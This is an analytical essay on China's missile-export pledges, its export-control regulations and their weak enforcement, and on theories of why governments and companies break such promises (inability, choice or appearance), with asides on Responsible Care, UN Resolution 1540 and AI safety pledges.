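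China could have regulated missile parts sooner, as it did chemicals and nuclear goods. Medeiros ties the long delay to Chinese anger at American arms sales to Taiwan. In March 1998, according to a leaked memo that Kan cites, the White House staff proposed more satellite launches, a blanket waiver of sanctions on them and support for Chinese membership of the MTCR, in return for effective missile export controls. China replied only that it was "actively studying" membership. That year it also reportedly offered to end its missile sales to Iran if the United States pledged to deny missile defences to Taiwan. The two sides reached no agreement.

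China therefore lacked missile export controls in the 1990s at least partly because it wanted something in return for adopting them. A Chinese official who said then that he had no legal means of stopping a shipment of missile parts might have been telling the truth, but his government had chosen not to give him those means.

### Twenty-one months without a list

The November 2000 pledge is the clearest test because it included both a ban on assistance and a promise to build controls. The United States had stopped processing licences for satellite exports to China that February. After the pledge, it offered to resume processing them, without promising to approve any, and agreed to discuss extending an agreement on commercial space launches.

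In early 2001, a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of components for two Pakistani missiles, the short-range Shaheen-1 and the medium-range Shaheen-2. The Washington Times published the allegation in August. American diplomats had protested to Beijing by July, and Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke there of "outstanding issues" over China's pledge. On 1 September 2001 the State Department imposed two years of sanctions on China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying Category II technology to Pakistan.

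The sanctions reached well beyond that company because the Helms Amendment, a provision of US law, extends such penalties to all Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft. The whole Chinese launch industry therefore lost its access to American satellites over one company's shipments. In principle, this gave Beijing a strong reason to police its exporters.

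Chinese officials rejected the accusation. Liu called the sanctions unwarranted, and an unnamed colleague at the Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press in February 2002 that Washington could not accuse China of breaking its word while the United States armed Taiwan. He said American arms sales to the island were "also a kind of proliferation". His complaint was about fairness and did not settle whether the shipments took place.

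China also appears to have argued that the pledge did not apply to older contracts. That same month, Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, said in Beijing that China should stop "grandfathering" deals signed before November 2000. The pledge's wording gives some support to this reading, since "no intention to assist" could refer to new decisions only, and the statement did not mention existing contracts. But a government can exempt a contract only if it knows about it, so if China did make this argument for the 2001 shipments, it must have been able to see them.

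Liu's claim that China had enforced its missile policy by administrative means since 1992 raises a similar problem. If those means worked, officials could have stopped 12 shipments to a well-known missile programme, especially after the American protests. If they didn't, China had overstated its controls when it made the pledge. The lack of a published list does not explain either possibility well, although it would have made it harder to punish the company afterwards.

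China also gained less from the bargain than the United States had appeared to offer. No president had issued a waiver for a satellite export to China since 1998, and none did after the pledge. The September sanctions closed the licensing process again after about nine months, and the launch agreement expired at the end of 2001. China avoided sanctions over its past transfers, which was valuable, but the promised reopening of the launch business led to no launches.

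Beijing published the missile regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, as Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage arrived to prepare for a meeting between Presidents Bush and Jiang Zemin. It issued rules on biological exports on 14 October, eleven days before that meeting. It had also issued the nuclear rules of 1997 and 1998 shortly before summits. China seems to have timed the completion of its lists to diplomatic meetings, regardless of the technical difficulties.

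Those difficulties were probably smaller than Liu suggested, because China modelled the missile list on the MTCR's. Still, 21 months was about normal for China. It took 16 months to go from its 1996 nuclear pledge to its first public regulations on nuclear equipment, which also followed an international list. China kept its promise to publish controls, and the much longer delay came before November 2000.

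Armitage welcomed the regulations, but President Bush left the 2001 sanctions in place because of doubts about enforcement. This was reasonable for a government that wanted effective controls, but it must have discouraged the Chinese officials who had argued for publishing the list.

### The 2002 system

Medeiros's account of the system in 2005 adds detail to the licensing procedure Liu outlined for dual-use goods such as gyroscopes. To register as an exporter of sensitive goods, a company must have a record free of government penalties, and the registration lasts three years. The Ministry of Commerce, which succeeded the foreign trade ministry, has 45 days to decide on each application, but cases referred to the State Council and the Central Military Commission have no time limit. Customs checks the goods against the licence before export, and any change to the sale requires a new application.

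Complete missiles and other delivery systems, which the first part of the control list covers, fall instead under China's 1997 arms export regulations, as do dual-use goods for military use. A defence industry commission handles these export applications and refers important ones to the State Council and the Central Military Commission. Only designated arms companies may apply, including CPMIEC and China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO), a large state arms maker. China therefore relied on senior officials and a few state companies for the most dangerous exports, much as it had before 2002.

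MTCR members start from a strong presumption that they will refuse to export Category I missiles. Kan found no such presumption in the Chinese regulations, which leave officials to weigh each case. Officials may still refuse such sales, but a company or a friendly government has more room to argue for an exception.

The catch-all control covers only goods that will go "directly" into a weapons programme, so it may leave out sales through a middleman. Srivastava, writing for the Arms Control Association, also raised the possibility that catch-all controls, which are meant for cases in which an official has a suspicion but no proof, conflict with a 2004 Chinese administrative law under which suspicion alone is not enough to block an export. He found further gaps in the rules on brokers, who arrange sales without owning the goods, and on cargo passing through China from elsewhere.

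Beijing added to its export control system after 2002. A government white paper of December 2003 listed what officials should consider when judging an application, including whether the buyer's country is developing weapons of mass destruction, has links to terrorism, and has effective export controls of its own. These criteria are sensible and resemble those in other countries' guidelines. To apply them, officials need time, information and a willingness to doubt the exporter.

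### Ten officials

Medeiros found that eight to ten people in the Ministry of Commerce handled export licensing for these goods. Many were recent graduates with little experience or interest in the subject. The equivalent bureau in the US Commerce Department employed a few hundred. Cupitt and Murayama counted about ten people in the Chinese division in 1998, so China added missile, chemical and biological rules in 2002 without noticeably enlarging the office that applied them.

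In 2004 China's export licensing officials still had no computerised database of past licences, refusals and foreign buyers. If a trading company in Dubai had been refused machine tools one year and applied for gyroscopes the next, an official would have had to remember its name to connect the application with the earlier refusal.

China was assigning eight-digit codes to controlled goods so that customs officers could tell from the paperwork whether a shipment needed a licence. By the summer of 2004, only about 35% of controlled goods had a code. For the rest, officers had to recognise the item or trust the company's description of it.

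Other ministries took part in licensing decisions, whereas in the 1980s the nuclear ministry had approved its own exports. Foreign Ministry officials told Medeiros that they had advised companies against some sales that Chinese law allowed, because the buyer or the goods might attract American sanctions. Disagreements between ministries could go to the State Council, but department heads settled nearly all of them.

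The Ministry of Commerce was in an awkward position to administer export controls because its main job was to promote trade. Its officials asked at international meetings how they could make money from administering the controls, which suggested to Medeiros that each division might have to raise some of its own funds. They also tended to accept companies' explanations without asking for evidence, and seemed unwilling to investigate large state enterprises. Some of those enterprises had the same rank as a ministry, so a junior official who asked NORINCO for its export records was in effect questioning a superior.

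By 2003 China's export control system could stop a shipment, at least when a foreign government identified it. That summer, acting on a tip from American intelligence, China stopped a shipment to North Korea of tributyl phosphate, a chemical that can help extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. Afterwards the government set up a rapid-response team from several ministries to handle urgent cases.

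In May 2004, 21 months after the missile regulations appeared, the Ministry of Commerce announced its first penalties under them. According to Medeiros, it fined a trading company in Jiangsu province and a chemical producer in Shandong province millions of renminbi for unlicensed exports. The Arms Control Association, apparently describing the same two cases, complained that China had released no details of the violations or the punishments. By April 2005 these were still the only penalties China had made public. Officials said two criminal investigations were under way but had announced no convictions.

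I would date the start of an operating control to 2003 or 2004, rather than to the publication of the list. Medeiros could not tell whether enforcement was weak because of a lack of political will or a lack of resources. He treated the shortage of money and trained staff as a sign of limited will, which seems right for a government that could have hired another fifty officials at trivial cost. But more staff would not have overcome the reluctance to investigate NORINCO.

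### Repeat offenders

The State Department imposed sanctions on Chinese companies far more often after 2001 than before. It sanctioned about half of the companies more than once, and American officials began to call them "serial proliferators". Kan's table lists seven decisions naming NORINCO between May 2003 and December 2005, all after China's missile rules took effect.

The table is better evidence of which companies Washington suspected than of how many shipments China allowed. Sanctions became more frequent once the controls existed, but this may not mean that Chinese conduct got worse, because the Bush administration was much readier to impose sanctions than the Clinton administration had been and could use a new law, the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000. Most of the decisions rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine, and some notices do not name the country that received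 the goods.

NORINCO's later record is more encouraging. In late 2004 it offered to set up an internal compliance programme if the United States lifted its sanctions, but Washington refused. The Arms Control Association's article described the offer as a sign of China's habit of bargaining over its obligations, since the company could simply have stopped the sales. By 2006, NORINCO and other companies under sanctions had begun to set up compliance programmes anyway and were seeking American training in export controls. NORINCO does not appear in the table's entries for 2006 to 2008. China Great Wall also set up a compliance programme, and the United States lifted its sanctions on the company in June 2008.

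Kan concludes that sanctions worked, because they hurt the companies' business. That is plausible for large companies that wanted to sell goods in the United States. If so, the improvement may owe more to American pressure on the companies than to the ten officials in the Ministry of Commerce. Even after this improvement, NORINCO, CPMIEC and a third state company reportedly tried in July 2011 to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite UN sanctions. As far as Kan's account shows, these were not missile exports covered by the 2000 pledge, but the attempt is hard to reconcile with a working compliance programme.

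### Karl Lee

Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also known as Karl Lee, had little reason to fear losing American customers. The United States first sanctioned his company LIMMT, based in the port of Dalian, in September 2004. Prosecutors in New York indicted him in 2009. By 2014 the United States had sanctioned him or his companies 14 times over missile proliferation in Iran. In April 2014 the Justice Department unsealed another indictment, the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, and the Treasury sanctioned eight of his front companies.

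China did not arrest him, although foreign reporters could reach him. A US House subcommittee noted that Beijing had made little apparent effort to respond to his activities.

This case differs from that of the ring magnets, where Chinese leaders could claim that nobody had told them. The American government had published Lee's name, his companies' names and the city where they operated, so Chinese police did not need to search every container in Dalian. China's 2002 rules already provided penalties, and the catch-all control could cover unlisted materials.

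The most likely explanation for ten years of delay is that Chinese officials did not consider stopping Lee worth the trouble. Other explanations could account for a year or two. Lee changed company names often, and a ministry that revoked one registration might have found him trading under another. Beijing does not accept American sanctions as proof of a crime, and some of his sales may have been legal under a narrow reading of the catch-all control. Washington's priorities may also have encouraged Chinese officials to let the matter rest. The day after the State Department announced the reward, its spokesperson said that the two countries were on the same page and worked closely on nonproliferation.

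### State companies or private traders?

American officials increasingly blamed private traders like Lee. In their report to Congress for 2011, US intelligence agencies described the Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme as "primarily private" entities. Kan's table partly supports this. Large state arms companies dominate the entries from 2003 to 2005, while Lee and his companies are prominent in those for 2009. If the shift is real, it supports the idea that Beijing restrained the companies it owned but failed to restrain private ones.

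State companies disappeared only gradually. CPMIEC came under sanctions again in April 2007, and another state-linked group, China Xinshidai, in October 2008. Kan also warns that "entities" can include companies with official support. The line between state and private companies is blurred. Medeiros observed that as small state enterprises closed, their former staff set up private companies that traded in related goods. A sale that would have counted as a state export in 1995 might count as a private one in 2005, even if the same manager handled it.

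American descriptions of Beijing's role also changed. In 2002 the CIA director testified that the Chinese government condoned some companies' activities, but that other companies acted on their own. In January 2003 he told Congress that Chinese contacts with Pakistan's nuclear weapons facilities might have continued "without Beijing's knowledge or permission". The next report, in April, omitted that phrase.

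The narrower claim that China stopped selling complete missiles to Pakistan is easier to defend. The M-11 delivery dates from 1992, and the later allegations about Pakistan concern components, technology and help with production. The leadership could keep its promise on complete missiles by itself, and did so after 1994, well before China had a licensing system for missile parts. China did not keep its promise about parts while it lacked those controls, and some exports continued in breach of it after the controls began to operate.

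### The MTCR application

In 2004 China applied to join the MTCR, a group it had long criticised as a cartel. Members discussed the application in Seoul that October but did not reach the consensus needed to admit it. They did not take up the application at their next meeting, in Madrid in September 2005. American and British officials told Srivastava that the obstacle was China's enforcement of its own rules. Russia and Britain gave China more credit for its progress than the United States did, but all the members agreed that China had to do more to stop sensitive exports.

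American critics of Chinese membership also worried about what China would gain. Members are exempt from some US sanctions, share intelligence about suspicious buyers and can block decisions by withholding consensus. These are reasonable concerns about a country whose companies were still supplying Iran. But the drawback of excluding China was that it had no say in the control list it had copied, and when members amend the list, an outsider has to decide alone whether to follow.

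The satellite incentive had also run out. In 2012 the US Defense and State departments recommended continuing to bar satellites from Chinese rockets until China controlled missile proliferation as it had promised. Congress then kept a ban on satellite transfers to China in law. By 2013 China had no profitable launch business left to protect, so officials could no longer tell missile companies, as they could in 2000, that their exports were endangering it.

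### The laws of 2020 and 2024

Chinese officials said in 2005 that they were drafting a single export control law, according to the Arms Control Association. The Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It gives dual-use, military and nuclear exports one legal basis, and allows the government to impose temporary controls on unlisted goods and to restrict dealings with foreign buyers who break the rules. On 1 December 2024, new regulations on dual-use goods replaced the separate missile regulations of 2002, and a single control list for dual-use goods took effect.

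China has a long record of building export controls. In 2001 it had no public export rules for missile parts, and it now has a national law, detailed regulations and a unified list. It has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since 2023 and for several rare earths since April 2025, and foreign manufacturers soon ran short of these materials. Its ability to hold up small consignments of specialised metals shows that it now has the basic means to stop a shipment of missile parts.

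American accusations have continued all the same. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies in October 2023 for supplying Pakistan's ballistic missile programme, three more in April 2024, and a research institute in Beijing that September. In April 2025 the US Treasury accused a network in China and Iran of procuring sodium perchlorate for Iran's missiles. The MTCR does not list sodium perchlorate, but manufacturers can turn it into ammonium perchlorate, a solid rocket fuel ingredient that the MTCR does list. Catch-all controls exist to cover sales of unlisted goods like this one to known missile buyers. Beijing says such unilateral sanctions have no basis in international law. The published notices rarely include enough evidence for an outsider to check the charge.

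## Why promises fail: inability, choice or appearance

The United States continued to accuse China over missile parts after China had built the export controls it once lacked, so missing controls cannot be the only reason promises fail. Researchers offer three explanations. The first is inability, where the promiser means to comply but cannot yet govern the people whose conduct matters. The second is choice, where the promiser breaks its word, or delays building the controls, because it gains more by doing so. The third is appearance, where a government or company under pressure needs to look responsible and can achieve much of that with a written policy or a new office, whether or not anyone's conduct changes.

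### The case for inability

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, concede that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply, and give reasons why this is plausible. Officials follow an existing rule because they do not have time to keep reassessing its advantages and drawbacks. A government joins a treaty only by consent, after its own departments have argued over the text, so the result usually suits its interests. Foreign ministries also put great effort into the wording, which would make little sense if they expected to ignore the treaty.

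If states are inclined to comply, most breaches must have some cause other than a decision to cheat. Chayes and Chayes propose three. Treaty language is often unclear, as the MTCR guidelines were about how to measure a missile's range. A government may lack the capacity to do what it promised. Large social or economic changes also take time, so judging compliance soon after signing can be misleading.

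Capacity matters most for promises made before controls exist. Only states test nuclear weapons, so any government, however poor, can keep a promise not to test them in the atmosphere. To keep a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, a government must change what power stations and drivers do. It has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, and find the scientists, officials and money to enforce them. Export controls resemble the sulphur dioxide case. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where Chayes and Chayes presumed that governments were most willing and able to control such sales. But they did not show that either government had tried hard to stop these particular sales, so the governments may have chosen not to.

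Their evidence from the Montreal Protocol is better. This 1987 agreement limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer and requires members to report how much they consume each year. Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully complied with the reporting rule. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries, and that the great majority of these could not comply without technical help. A government gains almost nothing by failing to report, so inability is a more plausible explanation than cheating, though some governments may have given the task a low priority.

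Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer help to punishment. They recommend money and training, better ways of settling disputes, and more openness about what each state is doing. They also allow for pressure, with other governments asking the offender to explain itself and dealing with each excuse until any further breach can only be deliberate. They cite a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the border. A treaty on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of the country. Moscow insisted for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. But Washington had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so keeping it would have put those agreements at risk.

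Only part of this reasoning applies to voluntary pledges. Chayes and Chayes see the care states take in negotiating treaties as the strongest sign that they feel bound by them. A spokesman can announce a pledge before anyone has checked whether the licensing office exists or can handle the work. There is therefore less reason to assume good faith with pledges than with treaties, while lack of capacity is at least as serious a problem. If inability is the main cause of failure, pledges that depend on controls should fail mainly until trained staff are at work.

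### What it takes to deter an exporter

Simple arithmetic shows why a government without controls can fail however sincere it is. Suppose an exporter cares only about money. It will obey when:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the forbidden sale

A Chinese company reportedly sold ring magnets to Pakistan for $70,000. Its profit was presumably smaller, though the sale may have helped it win other business. If we treat the full $70,000 as the gain and assume that the authorities catch one such sale in a hundred, the penalty must reach $70,000 ÷ 0.01, or $7 million, before the company can no longer expect to gain from the sale.

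| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters a $70,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $70 million |
| 1% | $7 million |
| 10% | $700,000 |
| 50% | $140,000 |

The government's intentions do not affect this calculation. If no law forbids the sale, the penalty is zero, and even perfect intelligence about exporters will not deter them. If nobody checks crates or keeps licence files, the chance of detection is close to zero, and no court could collect a fine large enough to deter them. A company with assets of $2 million can lose at most $2 million, so the authorities would have to catch at least 3.5% of sales to deter it by fines alone. Prison sentences are useful because of this limit. They also help when the state owns the exporter, because a fine then only moves money from one public account to another and may not affect the manager who signed the contract.

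In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) set out to explain why a surprisingly large share of firms meet pollution standards even though the expected penalties are low. They extended the usual model by requiring firms to report their own emissions and giving the regulator powers of enforcement. In their model, lower fines lead to higher compliance under plausible conditions, probably because a firm will report a breach and accept an order to fix it if the fine is light, but hide the breach if the fine is heavy.

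This is encouraging for a country with a working regulator, but a government that has promised restraint before building controls has nobody to receive the reports or issue the orders. It has to rely on exporters' habits and patriotism, or on officials who happen to hear of a sale in time.

### The case for choice

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) apply the logic of deterrence to governments. They argue that a treaty holds together only if a violator would lose at least as much from punishment as it could gain by cheating. The punishment need not match the harm to other states. They accept that most states comply with most treaties and that punishment is rare, but deny that this shows punishment is unnecessary. Simmons noted in a review of the field that some leading realists, who expect states to follow power and interest, would also admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

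They compare it to the reasoning of a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras now have 75% fewer rehearsals, and 15 in a district that has kept its funding. She hears similarly few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

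Von Stein's selection problem concerns which states sign a treaty, while the orchestra example illustrates a bias in the terms they agree to. Comparing signatories with similar states that did not sign can reduce the first problem, but it cannot show how the signatories would have treated a more demanding agreement, because nobody wrote one.

Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each would gain by cheating, and as the agreed cut grows, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5% holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including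 how much governments care about the future, but the general result is that deeper promises need stronger punishments.

The historical evidence mostly supports the view that states often keep agreements because the agreements require little change, and that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and the second would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade commitments became much deeper in the 1990s, and their enforcement became stronger too. Under the old rules the losing party could block a ruling, while the World Trade Organization approves retaliation unless every member objects.

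Some later arms treaties fit this pattern less well. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms required large cuts but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties were less demanding than they looked, because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles was about to disappear. That may be true of the strategic arms treaty, but it is a weaker explanation for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Moscow signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

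When states do break demanding promises, they often do so knowingly. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga came closer to 36,000 tons, and the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%. Both governments ordered these ships themselves, so a lack of inspectors does not explain the excess weight.

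A government can also choose not to create controls. For decades, states largely ignored the catch limits of international fishing commissions. Monitoring catches is expensive, but the main offenders included rich states that could have paid for it. They saw little reason to restrain their own boats when other countries would not. Downs and colleagues suspect that political leaders often want trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them give way when an industry lobbies hard. A leader drafting a pledge can get the same freedom by leaving out the deadline or understaffing the licensing office.

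If choice is the main cause, easy promises should be kept even without controls, and demanding ones should fail first where the profits are largest. Controls should appear when somebody imposes serious consequences for not having them.

### Oil tankers and two ways to read a success

Both sides in this dispute cite the case of oil tankers, which used to carry seawater as ballast in their empty oil tanks and pump the oily water into the sea. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but nobody could easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean. According to Downs and colleagues, discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments required new tankers to carry ballast in separate tanks, where it never touches the oil. Almost every shipowner complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

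Chayes and Chayes attribute the success to a rule that shipping authorities could monitor easily. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine for a discharge.

The change raised both the chance of detection and the penalty, so the case cannot show which mattered more. But a well-chosen rule can reduce the capacity needed to keep a promise. Here, governments could inspect ships in harbour instead of patrolling the oceans. The separate tanks also physically prevent most of the pollution, even if a captain does not fear punishment. This makes the tanker rule a better model than a fine for governing AI agents.

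### The case for appearance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many of the departments, policies and procedures in organisations barely affect the work and exist because society has come to regard them as proper. The usual explanation had been that they coordinate what people do. An organisation that adopts them gains support, money and protection from blame, whether or not they work. A company looks negligent without safety rules and a safety department, and No Smoking signs help protect it from that accusation even if nobody enforces them. Managers commission economic forecasts that nobody may read or believe, and can later cite them to show that a failed plan was prudent.

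General rules of this kind often fit badly with daily work, and strict enforcement would expose the mismatch. Managers therefore decouple the rules from the work. They delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid measuring results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information about cure rates. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and government agencies often cooperate, because they find it easier to accept credentials than to inspect the work.

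Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. Staff who believe in the official policy may work hard to achieve its aims informally, and the resulting confidence can keep an organisation running. The theory therefore allows for sincere people at every level, which makes it harder to refute, because almost any new office could be there for show.

They point out that an organisation can respond to criticism by promising to reform, but that this amounts to admitting its present arrangements are inadequate. A promiser who cares mainly about appearances would therefore rather claim to have adequate controls already, as China did in 2000 when it pointed to existing measures. By the same reasoning, a government that admits it has no control list and will need two years to write one is probably more sincere than one that claims its controls are already adequate.

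Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsidered the theory of decoupling because organisations face growing pressure to bring their practices into line with their policies. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, report that Bromley and Powell call the two forms of decoupling "policy-practice" and "means-ends". The two forms call for different remedies. In means-ends decoupling, an AI company might run every test that its safety policy requires, but the tests miss the dangerous ability. An auditor who checks only whether the tests took place will approve the company. More such audits might even make things worse, by taking up the time of people who could have designed better tests.

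A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone planning it. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unplanned. An outsider who sees only the gap could easily conclude that a badly organised company was being cynical.

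Promises made for show can also have real effects later. Chayes and Chayes accept that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of obeying them, but they credit these agreements with helping to set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which contained human rights provisions for Eastern Europe, was not legally binding. Their claim about the revolutions is plausible, but they do not test it against the other causes.

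An empty promise probably has little effect unless people can see when it is broken. Xinyuan Dai contrasts the NPT and its inspections with most human rights treaties. People know when their own government jails its critics, and campaigners can quote its promises back to it. Few citizens see a shipment of gyroscopes, so breaking an export pledge made for show is less likely to embarrass a government. A company's safety pledge falls between the two, because employees can see much of what happens but may have signed agreements not to talk about it.

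### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

A chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the American industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989. Members of the programme promised to reduce accidents and pollution and to involve local communities in decisions. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Members therefore had a motive to improve their image, but a sincere wish to prevent another Bhopal would have led to the same programme.

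Lenox describes three difficulties with such schemes. Adverse selection means the worst polluters may be the keenest to join, because they gain most from a respectable label. Moral hazard means a company may relax once it has joined, if outsiders cannot see what it does. Free riding means a company can leave the costly improvements to others and still benefit when the industry's reputation recovers. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a study for an Australian research council, had already identified collective action problems and other weaknesses in Responsible Care.

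*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the programme to test two predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected shared standards to make good environmental practice normal among members. Critics expected members to exploit the programme unless it could punish them. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome the pressure of even a powerful industry programme, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

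Pollution from the industry was falling during these years, but that alone does not show that the programme worked. Lenox told a student newspaper that the industry was becoming cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The baseline problem therefore applies here too, because a chemical company could have joined, done nothing new and still reported lower emissions.

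In Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that the programme now included mandatory security measures with third-party verification. He also cited praise for Responsible Care at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg. Outside verification directly addresses the study's criticism. The praise is evidence of the programme's good reputation, which Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to gain whether or not its factories became cleaner.

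King later wrote that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he says that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. If he is right, a weak pledge can acquire real controls, but Responsible Care needed about 13 years and some unwelcome research to do so.

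The study counts against inability as the main explanation, because large American chemical companies in the 1990s had engineers, managers and money, and directly controlled their own factories. It is less useful for distinguishing choice from appearance, because the two worked together. The label was valuable, and without sanctions a member could benefit from it with little effort.

### Telling the explanations apart

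Each explanation leads to different expectations about things that outsiders can sometimes observe.

| What to look for | If inability | If choice | If appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where breaches occur | Among people the leaders hardly know | Where the gains are largest | Where nobody is looking |
| Unprofitable duties, such as filing reports | Often late or missing | Usually done | Done if the public will see them |
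| An offer of free training or equipment | Accepted, and breaches fall | Little effect on breaches | Accepted and announced, then little used |
| A foreign government names an offender | The authorities stop it | They leave it alone while it is useful | They act if the case becomes public |
| A larger penalty for the promiser | Slow improvement at best | Fairly quick improvement | New policies and announcements |
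| A request to inspect | Little reason to refuse | Refused where breaches are profitable | Granted for documents, not for results |

A promiser's response to a named offender is probably the most informative evidence, because the promiser no longer has to detect the offender itself. China's inaction over Karl Lee is therefore much stronger evidence against inability than another list of suspicious shipments would be. But the promiser may reasonably doubt the accusation, so the test works best when the accuser shares its evidence.

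The response to a larger penalty is harder to interpret. NORINCO's shift towards compliance programmes under American sanctions makes it look as if its earlier failures were a choice. But a promiser that lacked capacity may also respond to a penalty by hiring the staff it needed. The speed of the change helps to distinguish inability from choice, because managers can cancel a contract in a week, but training licensing officers takes months or years.

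Refusing an inspection proves little by itself, because governments and companies have legitimate secrets. It is stronger evidence when they also reject inspectors they could bind to secrecy, or show inspectors their written procedures but not a sample of their decisions.

Different explanations can also apply to different people within the same government or company. A president may sincerely want to stop missile sales while the trade ministry enjoys the revenue and the foreign ministry wants something to announce at a summit. The explanation can change over time, too. A company may set up a safety team to satisfy critics, and the people it hires may then take the job seriously.

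It helps to ask when the promiser learned of a breach and what it did in the following weeks. A lack of controls is a reasonable excuse before that date, at least if the promiser was trying to build them. That excuse is not enough afterwards if a leader could have stopped the conduct with a telephone call.

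## States required to build export controls after 2004

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate laws" to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the means of delivering them, away from non-state actors (WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). The Council tried to end the excuse that a government had no power under its own law to stop an illegal shipment it had heard about.

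Unlike a voluntary commitment, Resolution 1540 binds states that never agreed to it, because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. If governments lacked export controls mostly because nobody had required them, the resolution should have produced them fairly quickly. It should have changed much less on its own if governments lacked officials, money or interest.

Twelve weeks before the vote, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. His laboratory at Kahuta had reportedly received the Chinese ring magnets. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It traded through companies in Dubai and ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia, so Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia all clearly had gaps to close in their export controls.

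### What the resolution requires

The first paragraph of the resolution forbids states to help non-state actors obtain these weapons. The second requires states to make it a crime for non-state actors to try to obtain them. The third requires each state to have working domestic controls: accounting for dangerous materials, guarding them, policing the border, and controlling exports, transit and trans-shipment (moving cargo from one ship to another on the way to its destination).

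Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body acting without the lawful authority of a state. A government's decision to sell a missile to another government therefore falls largely outside its rules and is left to other treaties and pledges. The ring magnet sale is harder to classify, because if Beijing really had not approved it, it was close to the kind of trade the resolution requires states to prevent.

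The Council did not define an "appropriate" law or set a date by which states had to pass one. The only firm date was for a first report, which the Council called on states to submit by 28 October 2004, six months after the vote. According to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, the report was to cover steps that states had taken "or intend to take", so a government could submit a full report on controls it had only said it would introduce.

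The Security Council resolution also has no inspectors to check whether states have met their legal duty to build effective controls. According to *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), no international measure requires anyone to evaluate how well national trade controls work across the world.

### What an X in the matrix means

The Council created a committee of its own members to follow states' work on the resolution. The committee's experts keep a table, or matrix, for each state, with a field for each element of the resolution. They fill it in mainly from the state's own reports, but also use other official information. The state then comments on the draft, and the committee publishes the matrix only with the state's consent.

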